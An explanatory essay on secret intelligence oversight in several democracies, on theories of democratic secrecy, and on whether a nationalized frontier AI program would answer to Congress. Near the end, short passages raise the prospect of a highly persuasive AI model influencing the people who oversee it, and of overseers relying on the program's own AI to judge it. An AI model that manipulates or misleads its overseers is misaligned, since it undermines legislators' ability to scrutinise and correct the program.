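In 2026 the CTIVD reported on bulk datasets, large collections of data that are mostly about people the services are not investigating and never will investigate. It found that the services' logs were not good enough to guard against employees looking at data without permission, and that the services had exempted some technical datasets from the usual safeguards without a legal basis. Ministers accepted both findings on July 1, 2026, in the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*, but said better logging would take time.

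The Dutch government rejected one recommendation. The CTIVD wanted rules on when to assess several datasets together, since two harmless collections may reveal a great deal about a person once an analyst combines them. The government replied that such rules could put even the least intrusive data under heavy restrictions.

A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 makes some of the CTIVD's decisions binding, including those on how long the services may keep using a bulk dataset. On most other matters it can only persuade. For example, it told the services in December 2023 that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no proper legal basis. Ministers disagreed, and in February 2025 the CTIVD took the dispute to parliament.

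The Dutch parliament has its own secret committee, the CIVD, which receives the findings that the CTIVD cannot publish. The committee can also ask the CTIVD to investigate. At its request, the CTIVD examined how the civilian service had dealt with Ahmad Mola Nissi, an Iranian-Dutch activist who was shot dead in The Hague in 2017. The CIVD says its members discussed the report, but the public cannot read it.

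The expert model has practical problems too. The government promised the CTIVD ten more posts in 2022, but it could not fill most of them until 2025 because it had no secure workspace for the new staff.

### Crypto AG

Switzerland shows that a strong legal right to information can fail for decades. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and the BND secretly bought the company in 1970. They had it sell many customers machines with weak encryption, then read those customers' messages. The BND sold its share in 1993, but the CIA kept the operation going until 2018. Swiss, German and American journalists exposed it in February 2020.

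The Swiss Parliament created its Control Delegation in 1992, after a scandal over secret police files. The delegation has three members from each chamber, and under the Swiss constitution officials cannot cite secrecy to withhold information from it.

The delegation investigated Crypto AG and reported in November 2020. It found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it was exporting weak encryption machines. The service later used this knowledge to gather its own intelligence. According to the delegation, the service's leaders kept the secret from the government for most of that time. The defense minister, Viola Amherd, learned of it in 2019 and told the rest of the cabinet that November. A CIA history that the journalists obtained claimed that one of her predecessors, Kaspar Villiger, had known in the 1990s,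 but he denied it. Most members of Parliament found out from the news, about 26 years after the service did.

The delegation thought the cooperation with the Americans had been legal, but it criticized the failure to inform the government. For a neutral country, the political risk was enormous.

An earlier warning came from Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman whom Iran imprisoned in 1992 on suspicion of spying. After his release, he said publicly that the company's machines might be rigged. Swiss police looked into the claim in the 1990s and found no proof. The delegation could have demanded the intelligence service's files on the company at any time, but the police had apparently cleared the company, and the few officials who knew the truth had no reason to volunteer it.

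### Canada and Australia

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians dates from 2017. Like Britain's committee, it reports to the prime minister, who can remove passages before publication. The prime minister also chooses its members. A minister can block a review of a current operation by deciding that the review would harm national security. The law that created the committee removed its members' parliamentary immunity for revealing secrets, so a member who read classified documents into the record, as Senator Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers, would risk prosecution.

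In June 2024 the committee reported that some members of Parliament had knowingly or half-knowingly helped foreign governments interfere in Canadian politics. The published version named nobody, so voters could not tell which members it meant. Marie-Josée Hogue, a judge who led a public inquiry, reviewed the same intelligence. In January 2025 she reported finding no evidence of traitors in Parliament, and said that some of the committee's conclusions were firmer than the intelligence justified. Oversight bodies can raise false alarms as well as miss real problems, and this one was noticed only because a second reviewer had full access to the intelligence. Canada also has an expert agency, created in 2019, that can see almost everything except cabinet secrets.

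Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security has narrower powers than Canada's committee. It reviews the agencies' spending and administration and examines proposed security laws, but the law bars it from reviewing particular operations, whether past, present or planned. An inspector general checks the agencies' conduct and has strong powers to demand evidence. In 2025 the government proposed a bill to extend the oversight of both from six intelligence agencies to all ten, but the committee would still be unable to review particular operations.

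### What goes with better detection?

Giving people who understand an agency's systems routine access to them seems to help most. Officials might not mention a fault like the Dutch logging problem at a hearing, because they might not know about it themselves. An investigator who checks the system to see who opened a particular file will notice that the record is incomplete. Overseers who can search without announcing what they want also do not have to rely on officials to choose honest examples.

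Legal access alone helps much less. The Swiss delegation had a stronger right to information than the Norwegian committee, but it would have had to suspect Crypto AG before it could use that right. Norway's cable system, by contrast, was public. Parliament had debated it, a statute described what the service could store, and the service had to keep a list of its metadata for the committee. Inspectors who know a system exists and what it is supposed to do can check whether it does that, but they may be no better than legislators at discovering a program whose existence is secret.

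Overseers also have trouble following cooperation between agencies. The CTIVD points out that intelligence services share large amounts of data across borders, but overseers in different countries cannot discuss secrets with one another. A Dutch inspector can see what the Dutch services sent to a partner but not what the partner did with it.

Norway and the Netherlands both have appointed members, direct access, technical specialists and fairly small agencies, so this evidence cannot show which of these causes better detection. Neither country runs anything on the scale of the NSA or builds nuclear weapons, and a team of 24 that can learn how two Dutch services work might not manage the same with 18 American ones. The number of published faults is also a poor measure of detection. Norway's committee may report many faults because it publishes readily or because its agencies make more mistakes,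 while a German panel that cannot get the two-thirds vote it needs to publish will seem to have found nothing.

Most of these bodies also check only whether an agency obeyed the law. The EOS Committee may not review how effective the agencies are or how they set their priorities, and the CTIVD leaves efficiency to ministers, parliament and the national auditors. If Norway had run a program like the NSA's Trailblazer, the EOS Committee might have caught it storing data it should not have, but would have had no mandate to report that the program did not work.

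Other institutions do some of this work. In Germany, a small group from the Bundestag's budget committee approves the intelligence agencies' secret budgets, so a few legislators can at least refuse the money. Norway's auditors reported in December 2025 on the police security service's use of resources and found weaknesses in its computer systems. In the Netherlands, the president of the Court of Audit checks the services' secret spending. But the auditors have also recommended improving the budget information given to parliament's secret committee, the CIVD. According to the CIVD (2025), its members discussed the quality of that information several times in 2024 and decided to review the budget documents themselves to see whether the documents met the committee's needs.

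## Can oversight conducted in secret be democratic accountability?

Secret oversight can restrain an agency, but it counts as democratic accountability only to the extent that voters can find out how the overseers behaved. A closed committee can meet Bovens's definition of accountability, but its members are supposed to answer to voters in turn, and critics argue that secrecy prevents this. Their argument goes as follows:

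1. Democratic accountability requires that citizens can judge the people who act for them.
2. Citizens cannot judge what they cannot know.
3. Nobody outside a secret committee can watch its members at work.
4. Secret oversight therefore moves the problem from the executive to the committee.

In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), the political theorist Rahul Sagar wrote that giving legislators or judges the final say over secrets "shifts rather than resolves the threat of abuse". Even if a legislature could fix practical problems such as poor access to information, he argued, voters would still have no good reason to trust its oversight committee, because they could not see what it did with that access. He expanded the argument in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013).

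### Trusting a representative

Voters already leave most decisions to people they trust. A representative votes on hundreds of bills that her constituents never read, and they judge her by the few issues they follow and by her general honesty. A defender of secret oversight can say that intelligence committee work is no different. Sagar partly agrees. He says these officials' secret decisions are legitimate in a minimal democratic sense, because the people elected the officials and approved their offices.

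The essay *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches the question through what philosophers call the content-independence of political authority, meaning that a law binds people because of who made it, whether or not they agree with what it requires. By that reasoning, a committee might have the authority to make decisions that voters never see, but this authority would not by itself make the committee accountable for them.

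The comparison with unread bills also leaves out the people outside the legislature who read them. If a farm bill contains a bad clause, a farmers' association or a rival candidate can find it and tell everyone else. In the *Federalist Papers*, Alexander Hamilton relied on a similar safeguard against misuse of the army. He thought at least one legislator would be discerning enough to detect a conspiracy and honest enough to warn his constituents. Sagar points out that a member of a secret committee is not allowed to give that warning. In 2011, for example, Senator Wyden could only hint at one.

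A member's public reputation is a poor guide to how that member conducts oversight in secret. Senator Stennis told the CIA's director in private that he did not want to know about a major operation. Mississippi voters could have followed his speeches for years without learning that he oversaw the agency this way.

When legislators conduct oversight in secret, the public cannot see the evidence and often cannot see the conclusions. Jurors also deliberate in secret, and most people do not consider juries undemocratic, but the public can usually attend the trial, the court announces the verdict, and a higher court can review it.

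### Debating the secrecy itself

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, looked for a way to give citizens some control over secrets without revealing them. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), he compared the problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because asking the public to approve a secret policy may destroy the policy.

Thompson's solution was "second order publicity about first order secrecy", a phrase quoted in *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*. Under this principle, officials may keep a policy's details secret if the public has had a chance to debate that secrecy. For example, a city council can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without announcing where the cars will be on Friday night. In an earlier book, Thompson and Amy Gutmann had also argued that citizens should be able to review the details after officials carry out the policy.

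American oversight partly meets this standard. Congress debated in public whether to create the intelligence committees, and anyone can read the law that allows the president to tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert action.

Sagar has two objections. The first is that explaining in public why something must be secret can give information away, and only the executive can estimate the harm, so it can always refuse to explain. For example, Gutmann and Thompson's rule would require a government that wanted secret prisons to win public approval for the general policy first, but a government that feared the reaction abroad would say that even this was too dangerous. The second is that officials who do give reasons can make them so general that nobody learns much.

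He used the intelligence budget as an example. William Colby, the former CIA director, had warned Congress that publishing even one total would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that the debate would soon expose the details. Congress has since forced the government to publish the larger total, and outsiders still cannot tell what most of the money buys, so Colby seems to have overestimated the harm. This supports Sagar's distrust of the executive as a judge of its own secrets, but it also suggests that Thompson's proposal can work when Congress insists on it.

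Public debate about a general policy may also fail to settle whether a particular program falls under it, a difficulty Thompson recognized. Voters could debate section 215 of the Patriot Act, for example, but not the secret interpretation that the government relied on. That debate would have formally satisfied Thompson's test, but it was about a different program from the one the NSA was running. To work in such cases, the test has to cover the government's interpretation of the law as well as the law's text.

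Officials sometimes reply that the public would have approved if it had known. Kant's publicity principle, which condemns policies that could not survive disclosure, gives this reply some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's test applies only to the principle behind an action, which leaves room for keeping the action itself secret. But the officials who apply the test are usually convinced that their policy is right, so they will nearly always conclude that it passes. The political scientist Rachel Myrick also describes a long-standing perception that the American public finds covert action unpalatable, and an official who shares that view can hardly claim to know that voters would have consented.

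### Deep and shallow secrets

Citizens often know something about a secret, even if they do not know what it contains. David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, argues that the amount they know makes a large moral difference. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what it is. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its very existence, so that nobody else can learn about it or influence it. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, and Pozen measures their depth by asking:

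- how many people know of the secret;
- what kinds of people they are;
- how much they know;
- how soon they find out.

Golden Dome is a shallow secret, because the public knows that the Pentagon is building a missile shield and can argue about whether it should. Stellar Wind was a much deeper secret until 2005. The atomic bomb is harder to categorize, because in 1944 everyone expected the Army to be developing new weapons, but hardly anyone expected a nuclear one. Pozen says that how deep a secret is depends on how broadly we describe it.

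His distinction between shallow and deep secrets applies well to waived special access programs. Anyone can read the rules that let the Pentagon create such programs, so the category is a shallow secret, but each program within it may be a deep one. Voters can therefore do little more than object to the category.

Pozen thinks citizens can consent to shallow secrets in advance. They can agree on rules, accept that they won't see how officials apply them, and judge the results later. He doubts that anyone can consent to a deep secret, because nobody can rationally approve future actions without any idea what they might be. He compares a popular vote allowing deep secrets to one giving up the right to vote.

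He would therefore have Congress require the executive to publish the kinds of activity it undertakes and its legal authority for them, but not the targets or methods. Such a rule would have exposed the government's reading of section 215 without identifying any suspects. Freedom of information laws and lawsuits help less, because a person has to know roughly what to ask for.

A shallow secret, one the public knows exists, can still do harm. The legal scholar Condon points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. People may know for years that an interrogation program exists without learning what interrogators do in it. Knowing about the program lets them demand an investigation, but they may not get one.

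### Who watches the committee?

Pozen also argues that the danger of a secret depends on who keeps it. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only CIA officers know of it, everyone who knows probably has the same training and assumptions. If a few Justice Department lawyers are told, they may stop the plot because their main job is to enforce the law, even though the public never hears of it. Something partly similar happened with Stellar Wind in 2004, when lawyers new to the program forced changes to it.

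Pozen considers Congress the natural body to provide this variety because its members are elected and each party has an incentive to expose the other's misconduct. But he thinks that the Gang of Eight has little capacity to constrain the executive, and that the simplest and most important reform would be to let cleared staff attend its briefings.

Sagar, by contrast, argues that party competition can distort decisions about disclosure. Since no member can disclose a secret alone, the committee must decide by some rule, presumably a majority vote. If the majority belongs to the president's party, it may cover up his mistakes. If it belongs to the other party, it may release secrets that embarrass him even when the policy was necessary. He adds that the executive can withhold information from critics. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about Stellar Wind from the newspapers.

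Judges would not solve the problem either. They know less than the executive about the harm a disclosure might cause, so they usually defer to it. *Rahul Sagar's Secret Leaks Reviewed by Eric Posner* notes that Sagar approves of this deference. Sagar says an independent regulator would face the same difficulty, because it would also make contestable political judgments that nobody could check.

This view seems too pessimistic about oversight bodies that publish some of their findings. Norwegians learned from the EOS Committee that their foreign intelligence service had unlawfully stored the subject lines of emails. So they can see part of the committee's work, but not which faults it missed or decided to let pass.

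Secret oversight can reduce abuse rather than just move the problem, because an abuse then continues only if both the officials and their overseers fail. Suppose officials would abuse 10 of 100 secret programs if nobody checked them. One committee would stop five of the abuses, and another would stop one. The first is clearly better for citizens. But if neither committee publishes anything, voters cannot tell which one they have, and they may re-elect its members either way.

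### Disclosure after the danger has passed

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that publishing a secret usually stops being harmful at some point, while the benefit of publicity never ends. On this view, overseers could judge officials in public once the danger had passed. But he admitted that in defense and foreign relations nobody could set a limit on how long secrecy might be needed.

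Sagar thinks the main weakness of delayed disclosure is that someone in the executive must decide when a secret has become harmless. Later presidents may have reasons to protect their predecessors. In 2001 President George W. Bush issued an order that allowed a sitting president to withhold the papers of earlier ones. President Reagan's papers were due for release, and historians expected them to contain information about the Iran-Contra affair and about Bush's father, who had been Reagan's vice president. President Obama revoked the order in 2009. Officials can also destroy the evidence, as they did during Iran-Contra. Even full disclosure may come too late to prevent the damage.

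Michael Colaresi, a political scientist, is more optimistic. In his book *Democracy Declassified* (2014), he argues that officials have a reason to behave well if they expect investigators to open their files later, and that citizens are more willing to let the government keep secrets if they expect to learn the truth eventually. According to the publisher's summary on NetGalley, he accepts that control over secrets helped make possible Watergate, as well as domestic spying and repression in France, Norway and Canada. But he thinks oversight can deter such abuses and reassure the public.

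Colaresi tested this by comparing democracies with stronger and weaker means of examining security policy after the event, such as legislative powers to investigate, freedom of information laws and press protections. He looked at public support for defense, military spending and success in foreign policy. Countries with this kind of retrospective oversight had higher military spending and more public support, according to *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis*, a later study of why some democracies can prepare for a conflict in secret and others cannot.

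These results are evidence against the common fear that oversight weakens a country's defenses. They are much weaker evidence that oversight catches abuse, since neither public support nor spending measures that. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would have scored very well on spending because its members wanted more reactors and weapons. Public support could also come from misplaced trust. The causation may also run the other way, since governments that the public already trusts may find it easier to accept oversight. The combined measure also includes the press, so the results don't show what a secret committee could achieve alone.

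Colaresi's argument also depends on how soon files open. A minister who expects to retire in three years has little to fear from files that will open in 25, beyond damage to his reputation. His party has even less to fear if most of the people who would have punished it are no longer voting.

A legislature could release some records sooner and choose them at random, so that officials could not pick the flattering ones. If 20 of a committee's 100 secret decisions were bad, a random sample of 10 would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one. Voters would then have some evidence about how the committee usually behaves, which would weaken Sagar's claim that they have no basis for trust. Some records would still be too dangerous to publish, and if officials could remove them from the sample, they might remove the embarrassing ones too.

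### When may an official leak?

Because Sagar finds the official methods inadequate, he concludes that democracies depend on unauthorized disclosures to the press. He dislikes this conclusion because nobody elected the leaker or the reporter, and readers usually cannot check an anonymous source. A government would also contradict itself if it authorized one official to classify a document and another to publish it. He hopes that competing news organizations will expose each other's mistakes, as some did after Judith Miller of The New York Times relied on anonymous sources for false reports about Iraqi weapons.

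Sagar therefore thinks that leaking should remain illegal but can sometimes be morally justified. Jack Shafer's review of *Secrets and Leaks*, quoted in *When are leaks legitimate?*, lists five conditions for a justified leak, while *Politics*, a profile of Sagar (Noden 2016), lists three "threshold" conditions. An official must have found real wrongdoing or an abuse of public authority, have solid evidence of it, and avoid causing disproportionate harm to public safety. The official should also disclose as little as possible and be willing to be identified, so that people can examine the leaker's motives.

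Snowden met some of these conditions better than others. He gave his name, and the court order to Verizon was solid evidence. But he also took many documents about foreign targets, which is hard to reconcile with disclosing as little as possible. It is also unclear whether the telephone records program counted as wrongdoing at the time, because the ruling against it came later and depended on the leak. An official who waited to be sure that the program was illegal might never have disclosed it.

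Pozen calls leaks too unreliable, partial and late to replace disclosure rules. He has also suggested that the government deliberately tolerates many of them. Sagar (2013) replied that legal, technological and political constraints make leaks hard to stop, even for officials who want to. If Sagar is right, leaks will probably continue, but citizens still cannot count on one happening when they need it.

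### A committee votes eight to seven

A hypothetical case shows how much voters can learn from each kind of disclosure. The Pentagon wants to test Slingshot, a weapon that destroys satellites. Its engineers estimate a 1 in 20 chance that debris from the test will wreck civilian satellites. A committee of 15 legislators debates the test in secret and approves the money by 8 votes to 7, so any one of the eight could have stopped it by voting no.

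If voters don't know that legislators voted on a classified test, that vote cannot affect an election. Voters will ask a member who studied the risk for weeks the same questions about taxes and roads as a member who ignored the briefing. If the test destroys a weather satellite, people may blame an equipment failure and vote for the member who promises to buy better satellites.

Now suppose voters know only that Slingshot exists. They can oppose weapons of this kind and ask candidates whether they do too. Scientists can publish their own estimates of the debris. But voters don't know that the committee nearly rejected the test, and officials can say that secret evidence proves the weapon is safe. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales made a similar claim in January 2006, when he said Stellar Wind had been "extremely helpful in protecting America" but that he could not give public examples. The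 FBI's studies that year gave his claim little support. Voters can't just disbelieve every such claim, because they let the government keep secrets on the assumption that some are true.

Publishing a committee's rules and its members' votes would make secret oversight considerably more accountable. Suppose the rules require a 15-member committee to approve any weapon test with a risk above 1 in 100, and 7 members vote against one. Voters learn that the test was dangerous enough to need a vote and that nearly half of the members who studied it wanted to stop it. They can then ask their own representative for a general explanation, and other legislators may request a closed session of the full chamber. A foreign government that already knew about the weapon would learn little more than that the test was controversial. If the committee published only the tally, voters could judge the committee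 as a whole but could not use the vote to decide which members to re-elect.

They would still have to guess which side was right. Many would probably assume that their own party had the better argument.

After ten years, the committee publishes everything, and voters can compare the arguments. They may find that one of the eight members never read the engineers' report. By then each House seat has been through five elections and each Senate seat at least one, so that member may have retired. There is also a 95 percent chance that nothing went wrong, which could make a reckless vote look sensible, even though a committee that approved 14 such tests would be more likely than not to cause at least one accident.

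Publishing votes immediately and the reasons for them later would do more for accountability than doing either alone. Voters could press members while the decision still mattered, and members would know that someone would eventually check their explanations.

### Constraint without consent

Secret oversight can constrain an agency, which may drop a plan because it expects hard questions from the committee. Overseers can also get officials to repair a fault, as Norway's committee seems to have done. They can record who knew what, so that a later inquiry has something to examine, though Gang of Four briefings do not produce even that record.

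Secret oversight cannot by itself provide public consent or the judgment of voters at an election. Both require people outside the committee to know something about the program and how their representatives handled it. Even partial knowledge gives them some control, if it covers the type of program, the government's reading of the law and their representatives' votes. A fixed date for releasing the rest gives them more. Voters have no part in overseeing a waived program that only a dozen legislators know about, though it may be well run and closely scrutinized.

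Defenders of deeper secrecy usually argue that it is necessary. Mokrosinska (2018) points out that most defenses of secrecy treat it as an exception to democratic principles. APA (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes threshold deontology, the view that citizens' right to accountability holds until a threat becomes so severe that the consequences matter more. The post uses Poland's cooperation with secret CIA prisons to question whether this argument makes the secrecy legitimate.

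Most citizens would probably accept such an exception in some emergencies, and there was a fairly good case for making one for the atomic bomb in the Second World War. Voters in 1944 could see that there was a war, but Sagar points out that the intelligence needed to judge whether an emergency is real is often secret too.

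## Would a nationalized frontier AI program answer to the legislature?

A nationalized frontier AI program would have to send Congress more reports than a private company does today, but classification would shut out many of the outsiders who now watch AI companies. Congress could end up knowing less than it does now, depending on how much of the program the government kept secret. The main published plans describe in some detail how the executive branch would control such a program, but they include much less about what legislators would learn or could stop.

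### Plans for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state control in June 2024. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online manifesto, predicts that some form of government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. Its goal would be superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, which he thinks will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world. He does not want a chief executive to command it. Courts, the Constitution and norms such as generals' refusal to obey illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, he argues, while AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". (He was probably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days.)

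This argument applies better to a seizure of power than to quiet misuse. Officers might well refuse to help a president overthrow Congress. But the secret copying of telegrams under SHAMROCK went on for almost 30 years, and the courts could not stop it because hardly anyone knew about it.

Aschenbrenner expects Congress to play a part, if only because the project would need trillions of dollars. He does not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. Senators have used confirmations to get information, including, in 2013, the legal opinions on drone killings. But a confirmation happens once, and Aschenbrenner expects the project's situation to change every week. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the project's checks and balances would operate.

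In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study for the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) worry more about the people in charge. They interviewed over 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. In their view, a political appointee overseeing the project might gain more power than any leader in history, and could use the AI to deceive the people meant to restrain that power. They want checks in place well before anyone needs them, but accept that checks slow the work and that officials would have to keep information about major decisions within a small group to prevent leaks.

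Their model is the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They ask how the project could be "ultimately responsible to elected representatives of the popular will", compare this to civilian leadership of the armed forces, and leave the question to the project's designers. The comparison does not answer it, because the military chain of command runs through the president and the secretary of defense and excludes Congress. By Bovens's definition, a chain of command is a form of control, and an officer who obeys it does not thereby account to the legislature.

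*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed design, though it takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds humans at all intellectual tasks.) Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts with binding powers. The project would need the board's approval before training a large model with substantially more computing power or using the finished model in the project's own research. The technical teams would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and the board could approve the riskier steps only by a supermajority. Any staff member who saw an urgent danger could briefly stop a training run.

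Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could choose the AI board's members the way it chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five nuclear safety experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Department of Energy can reject the safety board's recommendations, but the AI board's powers would be closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding policy on reactor safety.

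In this design, warnings about a dangerous model would go to the board, selected executive branch officials, the internal auditors and a team that estimates risks, but not to Congress. If the Pentagon ran the project through a contract, legislators might first read about the danger in an inspector general's report, which the secretary of defense sends them twice a year.

The president might also be able to start without Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. A project that claimed most of the computing power could in effect stop anyone else from training comparable models, even if the government never bought a company. Experts dispute whether the president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts. If he could, Congress might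 have no real say until the executive asked it for money, as happened with the atomic bomb in 1944.

### Control without ownership

The word "nationalization" can confuse as much as it clarifies, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. A government can control a company through contracts, limits on its customers or approval of its products, which is sometimes called soft nationalization. Aschenbrenner himself expects an arrangement more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than one that puts researchers on the military payroll.

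In 2026 the Trump administration used existing law to restrict access to frontier AI models. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump signed the executive order that set up classified testing of such models. The order said that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, and companies could volunteer their models for tests 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a commercial version with stronger safeguards, after officials learned of a way around some of those safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

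OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. In early August officials reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for testing but declined to publish it.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress (2026) objects that the president took this power without explicit authority from Congress. The center is a liberal think tank and a fierce critic of Trump, though it accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main concern is that outsiders cannot check how officials use the power. In its hypothetical example, officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The public has no rules to compare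 with what officials do.

Dean Ball, who drafted much of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, made a similar complaint in *Leviathan Waking* (2026), writing that the dispute over Fable left him with "no actual policy to criticize". In an interview that month with The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he warned that a government monopoly on frontier AI could have "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties under any president. He wanted Congress involved, and he thought secrecy would also lead to worse decisions. He argued that a public debate lets thousands of people work on a problem at once, whereas the administration was improvising its policy with about "20 people, 15 of whom don't have a ton of context for AI".

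Ball was about to join OpenAI, which has an interest in preventing a government monopoly. But he and the center disagree about much else, so their agreement on secrecy is some evidence that they are right about it.

The public learned about the export controls because a product people were using disappeared. If the government had owned Fable and never released it, officials could have restricted it without anyone outside noticing. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the unpublished framework, and members of Congress introduced bills on frontier AI, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further by holding hearings and requiring officials to disclose any restriction on a model. It also wants to let courts review such restrictions, and perhaps let Congress override them.

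### What private laboratories answer to

Private laboratories keep many secrets too. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and they report that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. Another, who had worked at OpenAI, said its board existed "to pretend to oversee the company". These sources are anonymous, and some current OpenAI employees disagreed. Companies make some of their most important decisions, such as letting a new model do their own AI research, before any public release, so laws that apply only at release do not cover those decisions. No general law requires AI companies to keep a congressional committee "fully and currently informed".

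Outsiders have several ways to find out what a company is doing. Congress can subpoena its records and question its executives in public. Customers and competitors can sue. Several states have adopted rules that make companies publish safety plans or that protect whistleblowers. Companies have published safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR, an independent research organization, to evaluate their models.

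The table compares a private company with two kinds of government laboratory.

| | Private laboratory | Open government laboratory | Classified government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress | Only what a statute or subpoena requires | Published budgets and open hearings | Secret reports, possibly to a few members |
| Subpoenas | Company must comply or fight in court | Officials may claim executive privilege | Officials may claim privilege, and testify in secret |
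| Lawsuits | Customers, rivals and the company can sue | Citizens can sue the agency | Few people could prove that the project had harmed them |
| State laws | Apply | Generally do not apply | Generally do not apply |
| Outside testing | Anyone can test a released model | Anyone can test a released model | Cleared testers only |
| Money | Investors and customers | Congress | Congress, possibly in secret amounts |

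The open government laboratory does well in this comparison because it would have to answer freedom of information requests, which a company can ignore, and would need money from Congress. Schneier and Sanders have this kind of institution in mind when they propose running the companies' data centers like water or power utilities, often under local or regional ownership. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

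Nationalization would, however, remove a powerful opponent of the executive. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the NSA reportedly honored those limits. When the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models, Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A government laboratory could not sue the Pentagon over an order, and its director could refuse a lawful order only by resigning. But nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the armed forces may use AI. Congress could write the same limits into law, which would give them democratic authority and apply them to Anthropic's competitors too.

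### Could a national project stay open?

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue for an open program modeled on the Apollo moon landings. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so he is not hostile to military uses. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology for many uses. Chessen and Martell think a secret AI program would put power "in the hands of the few" and make the public more suspicious of AI.

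They cite nuclear power, which lost public trust even though, by their count, it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They blame fear of radiation and nuclear power's association with weapons. That may be part of the explanation, but critics also objected that one commission both promoted and regulated reactors. An open AI program with the same conflict of interest might also lose trust.

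The strongest objection to an open program is that foreign spies could steal its models. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so a spy who copied them would have the model. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the project's researchers to work in secure rooms under constant monitoring. Harris and Harris think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

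This justifies keeping secret the weights and the details of how the project protects them, but not the budget, the legal rules or most decisions about how the government may use a model. It would be harder to decide whether to classify some test results. A finding that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon might guide others who wanted to make one, but legislators and voters would also need to know about it.

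### How AI differs from earlier secret programs

The government would struggle to hide the existence of a large AI project. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its energy use would reveal it to foreign powers. Almost anyone could also guess what a huge government data center full of AI chips was for, which was not true of the plants at Oak Ridge. Legislators would therefore know enough to ask questions, although they might not know about particular models inside the project.

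The pace of events would be harder to deal with. Anthropic's announcement, the executive order, the export controls, the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework all came within about four months. The twice-yearly briefings that the law requires for the most restricted intelligence programs would be too slow. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time computing power increases by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list agreed in advance. Congress could require the project to send some of those reports to a committee on the same schedule.

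AI also has far more uses than a weapon or a satellite. The essay *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable* compares it to electricity, which every army depends on but no government developed through a Manhattan Project. This range of uses is a reason to doubt that full nationalization will happen. It would also make oversight of a nationalized program harder, because a committee that funds a model has not necessarily approved everything officials might do with it. A satellite built to photograph missile sites is mostly limited to taking photographs, but an AI model might find flaws in the Pentagon's software one day and search Americans' messages the next, with no new hardware or request for money. SHAMROCK changed in a similar way when the NSA began to sort telegrams electronically, but that took years.

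Legislators can learn about AI more easily than the seven members of Congress who were told about the atomic bomb, one of whom, Senator Elmer Thomas, had never heard of fission. Any member today can try a commercial AI model and call researchers who disagree with the companies. A national project would probably recruit many of those researchers and forbid them to talk. Congress would have to choose other advisers carefully, because even experienced AI researchers may not know the technology's dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an informal poll at a leading AI conference in which many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence".

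The technology itself could also influence its overseers. Harris and Harris recommend that nobody on the project be allowed to question a highly persuasive model alone. The same caution would apply to a congressional committee. If its small staff used the project's AI to summarize thousands of secret documents, they would be relying on the program's own technology to identify the program's problems.

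### Matching safeguards to failures

Each of the safeguards below addresses a failure that has occurred in an earlier secret program.

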